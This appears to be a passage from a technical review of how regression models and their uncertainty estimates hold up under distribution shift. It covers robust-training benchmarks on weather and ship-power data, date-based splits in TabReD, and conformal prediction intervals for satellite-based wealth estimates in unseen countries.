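Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training rows, which lets a model rely on patterns that hold only in the most common conditions. Kolesnikov's Wild-Tab benchmark, which also uses ship-power data, tests nine alternative training methods designed to prevent this. They made almost no difference to a plain network's error on the shifted weather rows, but the benchmark contains further results for them.

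For each method, Kolesnikov drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the strength of any penalty, and repeated the search three times. The main results use settings chosen on the shifted development rows, and a second set of results uses settings chosen on the matched ones. The table gives both sets of results for plain networks and FT-Transformers, as mean absolute error on the shifted evaluation rows.

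| Method | What it does | Plain network, chosen on matched rows | Plain network, chosen on shifted rows | FT-Transformer, chosen on matched rows | FT-Transformer, chosen on shifted rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises average error | 1.803 | 1.741 | 1.754 | 1.724 |
| CORAL | Aligns the means and covariances of the groups' internal features | 1.811 | 1.741 | 1.795 | 1.702 |
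| MMD | Aligns the whole distributions of those features | 1.809 | 1.737 | 1.731 | 1.712 |
| DANN | Learns features from which a second network can't tell the group | 1.764 | 1.770 | 1.747 | 1.705 |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the error of the worst group | 1.837 | 1.734 | 1.784 | 1.699 |
| EQRM | Minimises a high quantile of the groups' errors | 1.791 | 1.761 | 1.753 | 1.698 |
| VREx | Penalises unequal errors between groups | 1.789 | 1.739 | 1.800 | 1.697 |
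| IRM | Penalises features that need a different final layer in each group | 1.793 | 1.737 | 1.744 | 1.728 |
| IB-ERM | Limits how much information the features carry | 1.925 | 1.742 | 1.723 | 1.716 |
| IB-IRM | Combines IRM with that limit | 1.768 | 1.759 | 1.745 | 1.716 |

None of the nine methods beats ordinary training in all four columns. IRM comes closest, but its gains are at most 0.01 °C. The ranking of the methods also changes from column to column. Among FT-Transformers, VREx has the lowest error when settings are chosen on shifted rows and the highest when they are chosen on matched rows. With settings chosen on matched rows, IB-ERM is the worst method for plain networks and the best for FT-Transformers.

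A few of the gains are larger than the variation between repeated searches. For instance, DANN lowers the plain network's error from 1.803 to 1.764 °C when the settings come from matched rows, with spreads of 0.007 and 0.020 °C over three repeats. With 36 comparisons and three repeats of each, some gains of this size could be luck. This one becomes a loss when the settings come from shifted rows. Kolesnikov concludes that ordinary training remains a sound choice, but does not rule out that new or heavily revised methods could do better.

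The training data may have varied too little for these methods. The data contain three climate types, which presumably serve as the groups, and all three cover the same months. Patterns that hold across tropical, dry and mild temperate climates may not hold in a snow climate, and comparing the groups can't show which patterns hold when the season changes. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the methods would perform with dozens of training regions spread over several seasons.

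How the settings are chosen matters more than the training method. For the ordinary plain network, choosing them on shifted rows instead of matched ones lowers the shifted error by 0.06 °C, which is more than any alternative method gains over ordinary training in any column, but raises the matched error from 1.29 to 1.35 °C. This approach requires some knowledge of the coming shift, which a weather service could get by measuring temperatures in the new region for a few weeks.

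More training data of the same kind hardly helped on the shifted data. Kolesnikov repeated the main experiment with random subsets of the training rows. As the share rose from 33% to 66% to 100%, the plain network's error on the matched data fell from 1.44 to 1.39 to 1.35 °C, while its error on the shifted data went from 1.76 to 1.73 to 1.74 °C. This agrees with the retraining experiment of Malinin and colleagues, in which adding rows from the missing months and climates improved results on the shifted data and slightly worsened them on the matched data.

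### Trees and networks compared again

Wild-Tab also includes CatBoost and XGBoost. Its table for this comparison appears to compare a network chosen on matched rows with trees chosen on shifted rows, judging by where the same figures appear elsewhere in the paper. This section uses only Wild-Tab models chosen on matched rows and compares them with the single models from the original Shifts paper.

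| Single model | Benchmark | Mean absolute error, matched (°C) | Mean absolute error, shifted (°C) | Increase (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Shifts | 1.19 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| FT-Transformer | Shifts | 1.18 | 1.77 | 0.59 |
| CatBoost | Wild-Tab | 1.55 | 1.87 | 0.32 |
| XGBoost | Wild-Tab | 1.45 | 1.84 | 0.39 |
| Plain network | Wild-Tab | 1.29 | 1.80 | 0.51 |
| FT-Transformer | Wild-Tab | 1.29 | 1.75 | 0.46 |

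Networks have lower error than trees on the shifted data in both benchmarks, so that finding doesn't depend on one team's settings. But the explanation that trees extrapolate poorly doesn't fit the Wild-Tab results well. In those results, trees already have higher error than networks on matched rows, where they don't need to extrapolate, and their error grows less under shift than the networks' error.

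Comparing the two CatBoost models is more informative. The one in Shifts has 20,000 trees and is 0.36 °C more accurate than the one in Wild-Tab on matched rows, but 0.04 °C less accurate on shifted rows, where the season and climate differ from the training data. The larger model may have learned fine details of the training stations and months, which would explain this result, although the two models may also differ in other ways. Such details would help on the matched test rows because these very probably come from the same stations as the training rows.

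### Adding noise inside the network

In *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to make a network's output change more gradually when its input changes. Their method, DIPNet, adds normally distributed noise to the input of every layer during training and prediction. The network learns how much noise to add. To make a prediction, it runs several times with fresh noise and averages the outputs.

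If the noise has variances v₁, v₂ and so on, training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss}+a\sum_j v_j-b\sum_j \ln v_j+c\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{output}).$$

Without the logarithm term, the network could reduce the noise to zero. The two middle terms together are smallest when every variance equals b/a, and the other terms move the variances up or down from there. The last term penalizes outputs that vary too much from one run to the next.

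Hao and colleagues prove that averaging over a suitable noise distribution reduces the steepest slope of a layer, provided the steep parts cover a limited region. The proof uses a wide uniform distribution, whereas the network learns normal noise, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained DIPNet is smoother. A smoother function also isn't necessarily more accurate, since enough noise would flatten any prediction to a constant.

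DIPNet was compared with ordinary training on the weather data for three small networks and three amounts of training data. Each cell gives the mean squared error on shifted rows, first with ordinary training and then with DIPNet.

| Training data used | 2 layers of 100 units | 4 layers of 100 units | 4 layers of 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0640 → 0.0562 | 0.0647 → 0.0528 | 0.0576 → 0.0547 |
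| 66% | 0.0898 → 0.0558 | 0.0723 → 0.0552 | 0.0822 → 0.0569 |
| 33% | 0.0741 → 0.0519 | 0.0599 → 0.0549 | 0.0662 → 0.0627 |

The values are far too small to be in squared degrees. They probably refer to temperatures rescaled to a variance of about 1. If the original standard deviation was around 10 °C, 0.0576 would correspond to an RMSE of 2.4 °C, about the same as that of a single FT-Transformer in the Shifts paper.

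DIPNet has the lower error in all nine comparisons on the shifted rows, by between 5% and 38%. It also has the lower error in every comparison on matched rows, but by no more than about 6%. No method in Wild-Tab was as consistent, though there are reasons for caution. The largest gains come with 66% of the training data, where all three ordinary networks did worse than with half as many rows. More rows from the same source should not normally make a network worse, so the ordinary networks' shifted errors probably vary a good deal from run to run, and the results have no error bars. With all the training data, the gain for the largest network is only 5%.

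An ensemble would also be a fairer comparison than a single ordinary network, because DIPNet averages several runs. For FT-Transformers in the Shifts paper, using an ensemble instead of one network lowers the mean squared error on shifted data by 13%, from 5.76 to 5.02. DIPNet's gains with the full training data are 12%, 18% and 5%. DIPNet could still be attractive where training takes a lot of compute, because it needs only one trained network.

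### Robust training without a test of uncertainty

Bondarenko and Malinin's team measure uncertainty with R-AUC, and Gilda's team also aims to improve uncertainty estimates. Kolesnikov and Hao's team measure only error. The best evidence on neural ensembles therefore covers both accuracy and uncertainty, while the evidence on robust training covers only accuracy.

Malinin and colleagues left methods such as IRM out of their experiments because they need group labels during training and don't produce uncertainty estimates. Uncertainty estimates are easy to add. A network trained with GroupDRO or VREx can output a variance as well as a mean, and several such networks can form an ensemble. DIPNet already produces several different predictions for every row, and their spread could measure uncertainty, as it does with dropout.

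CORAL, MMD, DANN and DIPNet could make the warnings better or worse. The first three train a network to represent rows from different groups alike. If this carries over to a new climate, the network will represent unfamiliar rows much like familiar ones, and the members of an ensemble may agree on them even when their predictions are wrong. DIPNet penalizes varying outputs, which could also shrink the spread that users rely on as a warning. A method could therefore lower the average error but have a worse R-AUC.

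## Tests that hold out time but not place: ship power and industrial tables

Every shifted row in the Shifts weather data has both a new climate and a new time of year. Two other benchmarks hold out later dates but no places, so they give some idea of how much difficulty a change of date causes without a change of place. One covers a single cargo ship, and the other collects eight industrial tables.

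### Predicting a ship's engine power

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added ship data from DeepSea, a company whose models help cargo ships choose routes that save fuel. Underestimating a ship's fuel needs could cause it to run out in mid-ocean. Sensors on one merchant ship took readings every minute for about four years. The task is to predict the power at the main engine's shaft, in kilowatts, from 11 columns. These include the ship's speed through the water, its draft (how deep the hull sits), the wind, the current, the wave height and the time since the last dry-dock cleaning.

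The relation between these columns and power changes over time. Sensors drift, and marine growth builds up on the hull, so the ship needs more power for the same speed. Water temperature and salinity also affect this relation, but no column records them.

The canonical split uses both date and wind speed. Training rows come from the 39.4 months after a dry-dock cleaning and have winds below 19 knots. Shifted development rows come from a later period of 6.6 months, with winds of 19 to 26 knots. Shifted evaluation rows come from the last 18 months, with winds of 19 to 40 knots. These periods add up to 64 months, which is longer than the four-year record, so they must overlap. Some shifted rows may therefore be no later than the training rows. Stronger wind is the only change certain to affect every shifted row, so the ship data don't test the effect of time alone.

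The hidden test set in *Shifts 2.0* is for the benchmark's other task, outlining lesions in brain scans. It consists of 74 scans from Lausanne, which stay private to protect the patients.

The matched evaluation rows probably have near-copies in the training data. The three wind bands have the same shares in both sets to within 0.01 percentage points, which suggests that the rows were drawn at random within each band. Because there is one reading a minute, a random draw would leave nearly every matched row with a training row from a minute or two away. A large set of decision trees could memorise those training rows and use them to predict the matched ones. The plain networks in *Shifts 2.0* have two hidden layers, of 50 and 20 units, and only about 1,700 weights for 530,706 training rows, so they can hardly memorise individual minutes.

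### The same voyages with calculated power

Malinin and colleagues also made a synthetic version of the data. They kept the ship's recorded inputs but replaced the measured power with the output of a physics model, which adds up the resistance from the hull, wind, waves and fouling. They then added noise. In this version, the columns contain everything that determines power except the noise.

A third test set, also synthetic, has 2.5 million rows, with each input drawn independently at random from a fixed range. It contains combinations that a real ship rarely or never meets, such as high speed in a severe storm. Route-planning software searches many possible conditions, so it may pick one for which the power model is badly wrong.

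The table gives the RMSE of four ensembles of ten networks each. The variational networks are Bayesian. The symbolic networks are DeepSea's own and have known physics built in, such as the rule that power rises with the cube of speed.

| RMSE (kW) | Real, matched | Real, shifted | Synthetic, matched | Synthetic, shifted | Synthetic, independent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,076 | 1,099 | 1,427 |
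| Dropout networks | 1,248 | 1,925 | 1,069 | 1,111 | 1,498 |
| Variational networks | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,069 | 1,104 | 1,446 |
| Symbolic networks | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,117 | 1,133 | 1,204 |

On the real data, the plain ensemble's error rises by 53% under shift, close to the 56% rise for the CatBoost ensemble on the weather data. The plain ensemble's mean absolute error rises from 863 to 1,414 kW, or from 5.5% to 8.8% of the measured power.

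On the synthetic data, the same change of dates and winds raises the plain ensemble's error by only 2%. Even that increase may come from the added noise, which grows with the wind, rather than from a failure of the networks. The inputs are nearly identical in the two versions, so unfamiliar inputs alone can't explain the 53% increase on the real data. The rest must come from how real power depends on the inputs. Strong winds may bring sea conditions that the columns don't describe, the hull may foul differently than the formula assumes, or the real power may be noisier in bad weather. The comparison can't show which of these causes is responsible, but it separates changed inputs from other causes more directly than the weather data can.

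The symbolic ensemble is the best on independent inputs, but a physics model produced the synthetic answers for that test, which favours networks with similar physics built in. On the real shifted rows, where the physics is incomplete, it is the worst of the four, and its error rises the most, by 68%. Malinin and colleagues' view that it is the most robust candidate for unseen conditions is therefore doubtful.

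### Whether the ship models know when they are wrong

*Shifts 2.0* reports R-AUC separately for matched and shifted rows, which the weather paper does not. The next table gives these scores in units of 100,000 kW². The percentages, calculated from the RMSE values, show the improvement over a random ranking.

| Ensemble | Matched | Shifted | Pooled | Mean of matched and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
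| Plain networks | 4.50 (44%) | 14.00 (25%) | 9.52 (28%) | 9.25 |
| Dropout networks | 4.34 (44%) | 13.59 (27%) | 9.28 (29%) | 8.97 |
| Variational networks | 4.15 (46%) | 14.07 (22%) | 9.13 (29%) | 9.11 |
| Symbolic networks | 6.39 (34%) | 22.56 (18%) | 13.56 (27%) | 14.48 |

The stated uncertainty ranks errors only about half as well on shifted rows as on matched ones. It still beats a random ranking, so it is somewhat useful in strong winds, but it is least useful where the errors are largest.

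The last column shows whether the uncertainty also rises from matched to shifted rows. If the uncertainty had the same distribution in both halves, every row would keep its relative rank when the halves were pooled, and the pooled R-AUC would be the mean of the two separate scores. If it rose on the shifted rows, where the errors are larger, the pooled score should be lower than that mean. For all three ordinary neural ensembles, the pooled score is slightly higher, so their total variance doesn't help identify the shifted rows as riskier. The symbolic ensemble's pooled score is slightly lower than its mean, though its errors are much larger.

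Disagreement among the plain networks rises under shift. Subtracting the ensemble's mean squared error from that of its members, as with the weather models, gives an average variance of about 84,000 kW² on matched rows and 235,000 kW² on shifted ones. But these are only 5% and 6% of the ensemble's squared error, compared with 11% and 20% for CatBoost on the weather data. The ten networks share nearly all of their error. This would be expected if something outside the columns had changed, since none of the networks had it as an input.

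The plain ensemble's uncertainty works much better on independent inputs. It improves on a random ranking by 59% and has the lowest R-AUC of the four ensembles (4.20, against 4.41 for the symbolic one), although its RMSE is higher than the symbolic ensemble's. Part of this advantage comes from the wide range of speeds in that test set, since errors tend to grow with power and are therefore easier to rank. The test set also contains only changes that show up in the inputs.

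F1-AUC, which here counts an error below 500 kW as acceptable, also falls under shift, from 0.517 to 0.387 for plain networks, from 0.525 to 0.398 for variational ones and from 0.455 to 0.267 for symbolic ones. The falls are partly due to fewer predictions being acceptable on shifted rows, so they are weaker evidence about the ranking than the R-AUC comparison is.

### Eight industrial tables, split by date and at random

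*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collects eight tables with timestamped rows and many columns, as company data often have. Four come from public competitions and concern house prices, home insurance, shop discounts and loan defaults. The other four come from working systems at a large technology company, and their targets are restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, car travel times and air temperature. The weather table resembles the Shifts one but is newer, and its 98 input columns come from weather stations as well as physical forecasts.

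They built the benchmark because earlier ones rarely allow a test on later dates. Of 100 datasets they reviewed, 53 probably drift over time, but only 15 of those have timestamps. They also found leaks in 11 datasets, including the matched part of the Shifts weather data, where the usual random split leaks information across time. This supports the earlier inference that the matched rows in the Shifts weather data have near neighbours in the training set.

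By default, each table uses its oldest rows for training, the next for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and the latest for testing. To see what the date split changes, Rubachev and colleagues made three date-based splits of each table from a window that slides forward in time. They paired each with a random split of the same size. On every split they trained four kinds of model with 15 random seeds:

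- MLP, a plain neural network
- MLP-PLR, the same network with each input number first expanded into several learned features
- XGBoost, which uses boosted trees
- TabR-S, a network that looks up similar training rows and uses their known answers in its prediction

XGBoost's lead over the plain networks shrinks under the date splits on six of the eight tables, including weather. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that trees may be less robust to shift, or may exploit leaks across time in a random split. On the weather table, TabR-S beats XGBoost under random splits but not under date splits. TabR-S looks up similar rows, which gives it an advantage when the training data include the same day's weather. The reversal is small, and on the default date split the two models are practically level, with RMSEs of 1.4666 for TabR-S and 1.4671 for XGBoost, presumably in °C.

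Scores also vary more from seed to seed under the date splits, most clearly for house prices, delivery times and shop discounts. In the ship data, the standard deviation of the RMSE between seeds also rises, from 47 kW on matched rows to 111 kW on shifted ones for plain networks, and from 8 to 304 kW for symbolic ones. A comparison based on one seed is therefore less reliable on later data than on a random split.

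The change in average score is harder to interpret than the change in ranking, because the two kinds of split test different rows. For loan defaults, errors can fall as the test dates move further from the training period. Rubachev and colleagues explain that later rows may be less noisy, and that a model trained on the later period would have done better.

Two methods designed for shifted data did no better here than in Wild-Tab. One was CORAL, with nine successive periods as the groups. The other retrained a network's last layer on the latest 20% of the training rows. On the weather table, CORAL had an RMSE of 1.559 and last-layer retraining 1.551, compared with 1.547 for ordinary training. Ensembles helped more reliably. An ensemble of MLP-PLR networks had the best average rank across the eight tables, ahead of XGBoost.

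TabReD scores accuracy, not uncertainty. For some tables, though, Rubachev and colleagues plot the disagreement within an ensemble of plain networks against time. For home insurance and house prices, disagreement and error rise together. The paper uses disagreement as a sign of shift but doesn't test whether it identifies which individual predictions are wrong.

### Which earlier rows to use for validation

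Developers usually train a neural network in repeated passes and keep the version with the lowest validation error. TabReD's default split uses the latest rows before the test period for validation, so the model never trains on them. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the test rows fixed and changed only how they divided the earlier rows between training and validation.

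Choosing the validation rows at random improved the test score by 2.17% on average. This is consistent with the warnings about random test sets. A random validation set contains near-copies of training rows, so its score is a poor estimate of future error. The set may still help to choose a good model, and drawing it at random leaves recent rows for training. Cai and Ye also propose a dated split that trains on the latest rows and validates on older ones, which improved the score by 2.18%.

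They tested two reasons for the gains, using three neural methods. Moving the training rows closer to the test period, with the validation rows unchanged, improved scores by 1.62%. Choosing validation rows whose distance from the training rows better matched that of the test rows improved scores by 0.59%. But house prices alone account for about three quarters of the 1.62%. On the weather table, training on more recent rows made all three methods slightly worse. For example, TabM, a network that imitates an ensemble, worsened from 1.508 to 1.526.

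The next table shows how the choice of validation rows affects the weather test.

| RMSE on later weather rows (Cai and Ye) | Latest rows validate (TabReD) | Random rows validate | Older rows validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.470 | 1.457 | 1.470 |
| CatBoost | 1.472 | 1.456 | 1.465 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1.472 | 1.447 | 1.465 |
| TabR | 1.478 | 1.463 | 1.473 |
| ModernNCA (also looks up similar rows) | 1.498 | 1.477 | 1.486 |
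| TabM | 1.485 | 1.468 | 1.489 |

Random validation gives the lowest error for every model in this table, probably because of the yearly cycle. Reserving a continuous stretch of dates for validation removes part of a season from training, whereas random selection removes a few rows from every season. This would agree with the Shifts weather results, where distance in season mattered more than elapsed time. The differences between columns are at most 2%, but they are often larger than the differences between models. LightGBM is third under TabReD's validation and clearly first under random validation.

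Cai and Ye also report that random validation increased the standard deviation of scores by 154% on average, compared with 17% for their own split. The comparison is unfair to random validation because its figure includes variation across three random splits as well as 15 seeds, while the other figure covers seeds alone. The 154% average also depends heavily on tree models whose scores originally varied very little. On the weather table, XGBoost's standard deviation rose from 0.0008 to 0.0064, which is still under half a percent of its error.

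A model can also receive the date as an input, which the Shifts weather rules forbid. Simply adding the year, month, day and time as numbers made three networks worse by 0.39% on average. Cai and Ye instead turn the timestamp t into waves,

$$\sin\frac{2\pi kt}{T},\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi kt}{T},\qquad k=1,2,\dots,$$

where the period T is a year, a month, a week or a day, and optionally add a straight-line trend. In this form 31 December and 1 January are close together, as they should be. The average gain over eight neural methods was 0.74%. But the waves can't tell a network how forecasts behave in July if its training data contain no July.

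Two later papers continue the work on TabReD. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) reports that its method for adapting networks to time improved the plain network by 2.09%, and that a neural method consistently beat boosted trees on later rows for the first time. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) makes the weather task harder by keeping only the latest 10% of the training rows, which come from late spring 2023. It validates on June and tests on July. The paper notes that more rows from that window would not supply the missing seasons.

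### Calibration on later rows

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) tests uncertainty under date-based splits, but only for classification and on small tables. Its model is a neural network that takes a whole training table as input and predicts the test rows in one pass, without further training. It learned to do this from about 30 million artificial tables. In each table, a second random causal model controlled how some of the causal links between columns changed gradually over time. The network thus learned to extrapolate drift into the future.

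The tests of the drift-trained network used ten real and eight artificial tables, each split at randomly chosen dates. On later rows of the real tables, the network's calibration error was 0.062, compared with 0.083 for the best version of the original TabPFN, whose artificial training tables had no drift, and 0.161 for CatBoost with the date as an input. On the artificial tables, the drift-trained network's calibration error rose from 0.038 on matched rows to 0.126 on later ones, so training on drift did not stop calibration from worsening over time, even where the drift resembled the drift in its training tables.

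On the real tables, the network's calibration error was higher on matched rows (0.103) than on later ones. The matched sets contain only a tenth of the rows from the training period, and calibration error tends to be higher on small samples, so this doesn't show that the network became better calibrated with time. On later real rows, the network was modestly more accurate than its strongest rival (0.736 against 0.712).

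### What a later date leaves untested

A test on later dates can expose drifting sensors, changing behaviour and leaks between neighbouring times, but it can't show whether a correction learned at one station works at another. A correction learned at a station last winter may still be right there next July, but the model has no such history at a new station.

The two weather benchmarks suggest that this matters. A single CatBoost model has an RMSE of 1.47 °C on TabReD's later rows and 2.60 °C on the shifted Shifts rows. The comparison is rough, because TabReD's table has different inputs and tests only July, and because the Shifts rows change season as well as place. CatBoost beats the FT-Transformer by 0.04 °C on TabReD, but the FT-Transformer was better on the shifted Shifts rows. Someone who chose between them using only later dates would have picked the worse model for a new climate.

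The ship data have a similar gap because they come from one ship with one propeller. The ship sails through different waters, but the split holds out no region. A second ship would also have its own relation between speed and power. In strong winds, the uncertainty estimates are a poor guide to which predictions have the largest errors, even on the ship that supplied the training data, and the benchmark doesn't test them on any other ship.

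## Satellite images of unseen countries: do prediction intervals still hold

Household surveys of wealth are expensive, and much of the developing world lacks them. Researchers therefore train networks to estimate wealth from satellite images in countries that have surveys, and use those networks in countries that don't. PovertyMap, one of the tasks in *WILDS* (2020), tests this by holding out whole countries. Where there is no survey to check an estimate against, a user has to rely on its prediction interval.

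Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested prediction intervals on eight datasets in which a network predicts a number from an image. They point out that Malinin and colleagues had tested only ensembles and had not measured calibration. One of their tasks is to predict wealth, measured by a survey-based index of household assets, from PovertyMap's satellite images. It uses 9,797 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 3,963 for testing. The validation images come from the same countries as the training images, while the test images come from other African countries.

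### Five ways to build an interval

All five methods aim for 90% coverage and use the same kind of image network.

- **Conformal prediction:** one network predicts a single number, and every prediction gets the same margin on both sides.
- **Ensemble:** five such networks each predict a number. The interval is their mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations of the five predictions, so it reflects only their disagreement.
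- **Gaussian:** one network outputs a mean and a variance, and the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way.
- **Gaussian ensemble:** five of those networks supply a combined mean and a total variance.
- **Quantile regression:** one network outputs the two ends of the interval directly. The training loss for the upper end penalises a true value above it 19 times as heavily as one equally far below, which pushes the end up until about 5% of values exceed it.

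These raw intervals may be too wide or too narrow, so Gustafsson and colleagues used conformal calibration on the validation images to adjust them all.

### Conformal calibration with ten errors

Suppose a network estimates wealth for ten calibration images that it did not train on. Its absolute errors, in order of size, are

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.36, 0.45, 0.58, 0.75 and 1.10.

For n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 10 errors and 90% intervals, the position is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the margin is the tenth error, 1.10. If the network predicts 0.4 for a new image, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.5.

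With ten errors, a 90% interval needs the tenth and largest error, even though nine of the ten are no larger than the ninth. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) uses ranks to justify n + 1. If the new image comes from the same source as the other ten, its error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the joint ranking. It therefore has a 10/11 (90.9%) chance of not exceeding the tenth error, but only a 9/11 (81.8%) chance of not exceeding the ninth. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors.

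The argument requires the eleven errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if they are reordered. It doesn't require an accurate network or normally distributed errors. A new country can break exchangeability. If errors there follow the same pattern but are 50% larger, the two largest of ten become 1.125 and 1.65, and a margin of 1.10 covers only eight of the ten. The calibration step cannot correct for this because none of its ten images comes from the new country. A later year can cause the same failure, for instance if new roads and buildings appear where the training images showed fields.

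For intervals of varying width, the calibration scores each true value by its distance from the nearest end of the interval, with a negative sign if the value lies inside. With an interval from 0 to 1, a true value of 1.2 scores 0.2 and a true value of 0.7 scores −0.3. Gustafsson and colleagues moved both ends of every interval outwards by the 90% quantile of these scores, or inwards if the quantile was negative. The adjusted intervals cover 90% of the validation images by construction.

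### Coverage in the unseen countries

The table gives coverage for the wealth task and three others. In the buildings task, a network trained on aerial images of Austin and Chicago estimates how many pixels show buildings in images of West Tyrol, a more rural area in Austria. The cells and chairs tasks use synthetic images with no shift between training and test data, and serve as baselines.

| Method (target 90%) | Wealth: interval width | Wealth: coverage | Buildings: coverage | Cells, no shift: coverage | Chairs, no shift: coverage |
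|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 1.58 | 87.1% | 63.8% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| Ensemble | 1.46 | 87.3% | 77.2% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| Gaussian | 1.60 | 84.5% | 69.9% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Gaussian ensemble | 1.42 | 86.6% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| Quantile regression | 1.59 | 82.4% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

In the unseen countries, the wealth intervals miss 13% to 18% of the true values instead of 10%, which is a fairly mild failure. If the errors are normally distributed and the margin is fixed, a drop in coverage from 90% to 87.1% means the errors are only about 8% larger than on the validation images. By the same calculation, the CatBoost ensemble's 56% rise in RMSE on the Shifts weather data would cut the coverage of a fixed 90% margin to about 71%.

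The intervals are also wide. Five example images in *WILDS* have wealth values from −1.11 to 2.35, and a conformal interval spans almost half that range. The two ensemble methods have the narrowest intervals, and their coverage is about as good as conformal prediction's. However, Gustafsson and colleagues measured width on the validation images. Conformal intervals have the same width everywhere, but the others may be wider or narrower in the test countries.

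Coverage varies between retrained models by less than one percentage point for conformal prediction and both ensembles, but by 4.6 points for the Gaussian network and 3.1 for quantile regression. These figures don't include variation from the choice of countries, which may be larger. *PGrad* (2023), which uses the same data, divides PovertyMap's 23 countries into 13 for training, five for choosing a model and five for testing. With so few test countries, an average coverage of 87% could mean 87% in each or, if all five are equally large, 90% in four and 75% in the fifth.

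The results for cells and chairs show that the calibration works without a shift, but not how often the wealth intervals would hold in new villages of the training countries. Coverage there might also fall short of 90%. Wealth is highly correlated between neighbouring places, as *WILDS* notes, so errors may be unusually small on validation images close to training images, which would make the intervals too narrow even before the country changes. In another of the eight datasets, brain scans divided at random by scan, coverage was 87% to 89% although the shift was slight. The change of country may therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

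The failure is much worse on the buildings task. Raising the conformal prediction target to 95% helps only a little, making the intervals 42% wider but covering just 73% of the Tyrolean images. Testing on Vienna or on Kitsap County in Washington State, instead of the Tyrol, made no consistent difference. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that the shift between African countries is smaller than that between continents. Across their datasets, coverage generally fell further below target where the error grew more from validation to test.

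### Withholding the doubtful images

A user might accept fewer estimates in exchange for more reliable intervals. Gustafsson and colleagues withheld predictions for images whose uncertainty score exceeded a threshold, which they set to remove 5% of the validation images. One score measured disagreement among the five networks in the Gaussian ensemble. Another was high when the networks' internal features for an image were rare among the training images.

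| Gaussian ensemble, wealth task | Test images withheld | Coverage of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No images withheld | 0% | 86.6% |
| Rare features | 6.3% | 86.8% |
| Disagreement | 13.2% | 85.0% |

The features of images from the unseen countries are hardly more unusual than those of validation images. Disagreement between the networks is more sensitive to the change, but withholding the images on which they disagree makes coverage worse. The averages in the table imply that the intervals for those images contained about 97% of the true values. When the networks disagree, the total variance is large, so the interval is wide enough. Most of the misses are on images where the networks agree, which is the weakness of ensembles described in the first section.

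Rare features were a much better warning in a synthetic test than on real images. When the training images contained 51 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, withholding 46% of the test images raised the Gaussian ensemble's coverage from 59% to 88%. An image with 190 cells looks different from anything in training. Gustafsson and colleagues do not settle why the method helps so much less on real images, but suggest that these may need better models of which inputs are usual. Another possibility is that similar-looking villages differ in wealth from one country to another, which no model of the images alone could detect.

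### Weighting the calibration errors

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) offers a correction for cases where the mix of inputs changes. It gives each calibration error the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where p(x) is the density of inputs like x in the calibration data and q(x) their density in the new setting. The margin is then the smallest error t for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,e_i\le t} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x_{\text{new}})}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

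With equal weights, this is the same as the earlier rule. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with two groups, and the ten errors above can be grouped the same way. Suppose the eight smallest errors come from towns and the two largest from villages, and half the images in the new country show villages. Each town image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each village image gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

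Without weights, the margin for an 80% interval is the ninth error, 0.75. For a new village image, the total weight is 8 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 12.5. Errors up to 0.75 have a combined weight of 7.5, or 60% of the total, and errors up to 1.10 have 10, or 80%, so the margin rises to 1.10. For a 90% interval, even all ten errors don't have enough weight, so the interval is infinitely wide.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that weighting reduces the effective number of calibration errors, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. A common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 6.4 effective errors for these ten. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, while a user has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies how to get a guarantee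 for the set at hand, which involves setting the target above the coverage needed.

Weighting assumes that the relation between input and target stays the same. It also assumes, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states, that every kind of input in the new setting could have occurred in the calibration data. Both assumptions are doubtful for a new country. In the WhyShift tables, changes in the relation between input and target caused most of the large drops in accuracy between places. The input densities in the two settings are also unknown. A classifier like the one in DISDE can estimate their ratio, but if vegetation and building styles reveal the country, nearly all calibration images get a weight close to zero and a few get very large ones.

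Collecting new calibration data avoids both problems. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that conformal prediction lost its coverage on tissue images from a shifted source and regained it after recalibration on 1,000 of those images. For wealth, this would require a survey in the new country, but not necessarily a large one. With 100 independently sampled villages, coverage would average about 90% and typically fall within three points of that. Villages sampled in clusters would provide less information.

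### Later years and other regions

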